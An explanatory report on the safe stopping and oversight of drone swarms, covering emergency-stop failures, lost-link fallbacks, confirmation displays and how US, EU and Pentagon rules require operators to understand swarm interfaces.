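Even a pause command can cause a collision if one drone receives it late. For example, two drones might be flying in line at 15 metres per second, 10 metres apart, each able to brake at 5 metres per second squared. The leader needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the follower misses the first message and starts braking a second later, it can't stop until 5 metres past the point where the leader is hovering. The drones therefore need collision avoidance that still works during a stop, or enough space between them to allow for a missed message.

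A mass return can overload the landing site. At Fort Campbell, RISE's operator set one recovery point where quadcopters with low batteries would land. This works when they arrive one by one. If all 84 aircraft in the swarm had to use a single point and one landed every 15 seconds, the last would wait about 21 minutes, and many would run out of power first.

Cutting a drone's power is occasionally right, for instance when it is about to fly into a crowd and the ground beneath it is empty. But the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, one flying at 10 metres per second at a height of 50 metres takes about three seconds to fall and lands about 30 metres further on. An operator who sees the drone's position two seconds late could misjudge the landing point by another 20 metres.

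Command names can also mislead. RISE's "Hold Position" tactic moved a chosen number of vehicles to points along a line and kept them there for a set time, so an operator who chose it to freeze the swarm would have set drones moving. Operators could also cancel a tactic and the tasks under it by scribbling over its icon, but a drone without a task is still in the air and needs somewhere to go.

No single stop command is safe in every phase of a mission. At the Orlando drone show, the pilot judged that pausing the show and recovering hundreds of drones was riskier than letting it finish. Designers need to work out the safest way to stop in each phase in advance, because the operator won't have time to do it after the first collision.

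### RISE's emergency channel

RISE sent ordinary commands over its mesh network and kept a separate radio channel for emergencies. A command on that channel made every aerial vehicle land immediately and disarm, so its motors could not restart until someone armed it again. Taranta and colleagues describe the channel only briefly and give no range, response time or success rate.

A separate channel is a good idea because the operator may need to stop the swarm when the main network is overloaded or its software has failed. But this one used the 2.4 GHz band, as did all the mesh radios, and some of the aircraft's radios used only that band. Strong interference in that band could have blocked both channels. A channel at a very different frequency would protect against more kinds of failure.

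The command also applied to the whole swarm, so stopping one dangerous drone would bring down every healthy one, including any above a power line or a roof. RISE had a gentler "Safe Land" tactic that found a nearby safe spot for one aircraft, but software that chooses a spot from a map needs the map to be right. RISE's model of Fort Campbell lacked the trees, so the operator had to mark them by hand as no-go zones.

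The emergency command covered only the aircraft, so the operator of a mixed swarm would have to stop the rovers separately. Otherwise, the rovers might keep driving through the streets where the drones were landing.

### Confirming that everything has stopped

Pressing the stop button shows that the operator wants the swarm to stop, but it doesn't confirm that every aircraft has received the command. If each of 84 aircraft has a 99 per cent chance of receiving a single stop message, the chance that all of them receive it is 0.99⁸⁴, or about 43 per cent. Sending the message three times would raise this to more than 99.9 per cent if the losses were independent. Losses often aren't independent, because an aircraft behind a concrete building may miss all three messages.

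After a stop command, the operator needs each vehicle to confirm that it has stopped, not just that it received the command. In a landing, the best evidence would be a report of zero height above the ground and motors off. A display could show "Landed 79, descending 3, no answer 2" and mark the five vehicles not confirmed as landed on the map.

A vehicle that doesn't respond may still be flying, or it may have landed successfully and lost contact as a result, because radio range is often much shorter at ground level. Until somebody finds the vehicle, the safe assumption is that it is still moving.

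- The control station keeps repeating the stop, on both channels if there are two.
- The display draws a growing circle around the last known position, and other vehicles stay out of it.
- Spotters look for the vehicle. RISE had safety spotters around the town during its missions.
- Nobody enters the landing area on the strength of the screen alone.

A vehicle can also stop without receiving an order, for example by starting its fallback behavior when regular messages from the control station cease. This stops a drone that can no longer receive commands, but every radio outage then interrupts the mission, and an enemy with a jammer can stop the whole swarm. How long the vehicle should wait depends on whether an unnecessary stop is worse than a few more seconds of uncontrolled flight.

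### Predictable behaviour after a lost link

When a drone loses its radio link, the usual fallbacks are to continue, hold, return or land. Continuing suits a planned gap in radio coverage, such as when the drone flies behind a hill, but the operator can't withdraw the order if people enter the area. Holding suits short dropouts, although a low battery will eventually force the drone to return or land. Returning works if the route is clear and the stored landing site is still the right one. Landing is best when the drone's position estimate is too poor for it to travel, provided the ground below is safe.

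Once the link is lost, the operator can't check what the drone will do, so the display should show each drone's fallback beforehand, with its timing and destination, for example "Hold 30 s, then return to pad 3". The operator also needs to know what will happen when the link comes back, as the two-holds example showed.

A link can fail in only one direction. If the ground station stops receiving drone 7's reports but drone 7 still receives messages from the ground, nothing triggers the drone's fallback. The operator sees "unknown" and assumes that the drone is returning home, but it is still searching. A more accurate label would be "No reports for 40 s. Returning only if it has lost our signal too". The display can show both possible positions until a new report confirms where the drone is.

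Other vehicles need to predict the fallback as well. If twenty drones fly straight back at the same height, they will meet near the landing site. Spacing their heights three metres apart takes up 57 metres of altitude. The same spacing for RISE's 84 aircraft would need 249 metres, about twice the 400 feet (122 metres) that US rules normally allow a small drone. A large swarm therefore needs several landing sites, staggered return times, or collision avoidance that doesn't depend on the failed link.

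People outside the swarm have even less information about what it will do. The aviation journalist Matt Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA's proposed rule would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. Aircraft arriving at or leaving airports would be among the exceptions. Pilots can give way to a drone only if they can see it and guess its path, and a drone that has just lost its link may turn round without warning. Ryan also mentions a GAO report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

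In a swarm, a fixed fallback rule that everyone knows is often safer than software that chooses the best response to each situation, even though the software might do slightly better on average. If nobody outside the drone can work out what the software has chosen, the operator can't warn a helicopter crew or clear a landing site.

Much of the evidence on lost-link behaviour comes from accidents, not experiments. With a system like RISE, which mixes real and simulated vehicles, researchers could safely cut the link to ten simulated drones without warning and ask the operator to mark where each will be a minute later. They could then compare the errors for different fallbacks.

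### US aviation rules

In the United States, Part 107 governs most commercial flights by drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Section 107.35 forbids one person from piloting more than one drone at a time. The FAA can waive this limit if it finds that the applicant can fly safely under the waiver's terms. Such a waiver lets one pilot legally fly a light show. The Orlando show operated under Part 107 and an FAA waiver, according to the NTSB.

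A Part 107 pilot must pass a test on subjects such as airspace, weather and emergency procedures. The test doesn't cover the ground station the pilot will use or require the pilot to find one faulty drone among 500. The FAA can add conditions to a waiver, but Part 107 sets no standard for how well the pilot must understand a swarm display. According to the NTSB, Sky Elements proposed several changes after Orlando: more setup time, extra training for all its pilots and a second check before each show. These measures are sensible, but none directly tests whether a pilot can tell from the screen that something is wrong.

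Part 108 would create a separate route for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, explains that qualified operators would no longer need a waiver for each case. The rule is well behind schedule:

- The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, almost a year after the deadline set by Congress.
- An executive order called for a final rule by early April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary.
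- In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on right of way and on how aircraft make themselves detectable.
- The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final rule since 10 July.
- Congress's deadline for the final rule was 7 December. The FAA missed it, as Ryan reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) the next day.

The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) lists the final rule as a future step. For now, a company that wants one pilot to fly many drones under Part 107 needs a waiver. The report says the agency has already used AI to improve the Part 107 waiver process.

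DLA Piper explains that the proposal would require companies to develop training suited to their operations, keep detailed records and make sure that staff are qualified and fit for duty. This goes further than a general pilot's test. But a record of completing a course is weaker evidence than a test in which the person has to find a silent drone. The final rule may also differ from the proposal.

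### European rules

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk under Regulation 2019/947. Flights over crowds or beyond the pilot's sight generally fall outside the low-risk "open" category. Most come under the "specific" category, where the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. A large swarm searching a town would normally need such an authorisation.

The usual method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), requires the display and controls to present information clearly and not confuse or unreasonably tire the crew. The applicant must also carry out a human factors evaluation, and the evidence required increases with the risk. At the lowest level of assurance, the applicant can inspect or analyse the interface. The middle level requires demonstrations or simulations, and at the highest level an independent expert body must witness the evaluation.

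SORA comes closer than Part 107 to requiring evidence that people can use the display, but it doesn't prescribe SAGAT or any other measure of awareness. Operators can misunderstand a label even if it passes an inspection for legibility. For a swarm, the evaluation should use the full number of drones and include lost links and late reports, because a display that is clear with five working drones may fail with fifty.

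### What the Pentagon requires operators to see

The main US military policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The interface has to meet three requirements:

- Trained operators can readily understand it, for example because it clearly indicates which actions are theirs and which are the system's.
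- It gives "transparent feedback on system status".
- It gives clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

The directive doesn't define transparent feedback. It doesn't limit how old a report can be or explicitly require the display to show the active mode, the reason for a change or the lost-link setting. One developer could reasonably conclude that operators need all of these, but another could argue that a row of green lights is enough.

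The requirements for training and testing are stronger. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and how to use it. Tests must be realistic and include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which matters for swarms that form patterns no single vehicle stores. After a weapon's first operational tests, the Pentagon's testing director can also require further tests of each new or revised operating state. Changes to the rules for moving between states may require new tests of the whole system. Retesting helps guard against mode errors, because a small software update can change what a familiar label means.

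Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. At the second review, they verify that the interface, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to let operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems don't need this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

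The directive also requires a weapon to end an attack or get further input from an operator if it can't complete the attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A weapon that has lost its link can't get that input, so it has to be able to recognise the limits and stop by itself.

The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles. A swarm of scouting drones could therefore use the same display as an armed swarm without having to meet these requirements, even though a collision between drones can injure people on the ground.

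A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline for the update was 3 September. The requirements described here come from the January 2023 text, so a developer needs to check for a later version.

### Information or evidence of understanding

The rules differ in whether they require the operator merely to have information or someone to show that operators can use it.

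| Rule | Information or training required | Evidence that operators understand the display |
|---|---|---|
| Part 107 with a waiver | general pilot's test, plus any conditions in the waiver | no fixed requirement |
| Proposed Part 108 | tailored training and qualified staff | training records, which are indirect evidence |
| European SORA | clear displays and controls | human factors evaluation, with demonstrations or simulations at higher levels |
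| Directive 3000.09, all covered weapons | status feedback and clear deactivation procedures | certified training and realistic system tests |
| Directive 3000.09, weapons needing senior review | the same | demonstration before fielding that the interface and training support human judgment |

Even the strictest entries let the developer decide what counts as a successful demonstration. Completing a mission with healthy vehicles and a good radio link shows little about how well the display would reveal a fault. A stronger demonstration would include a drone that keeps reporting "normal" while flying the wrong route, another that never receives the stop command, and a limit on how long the operator may take to find them.
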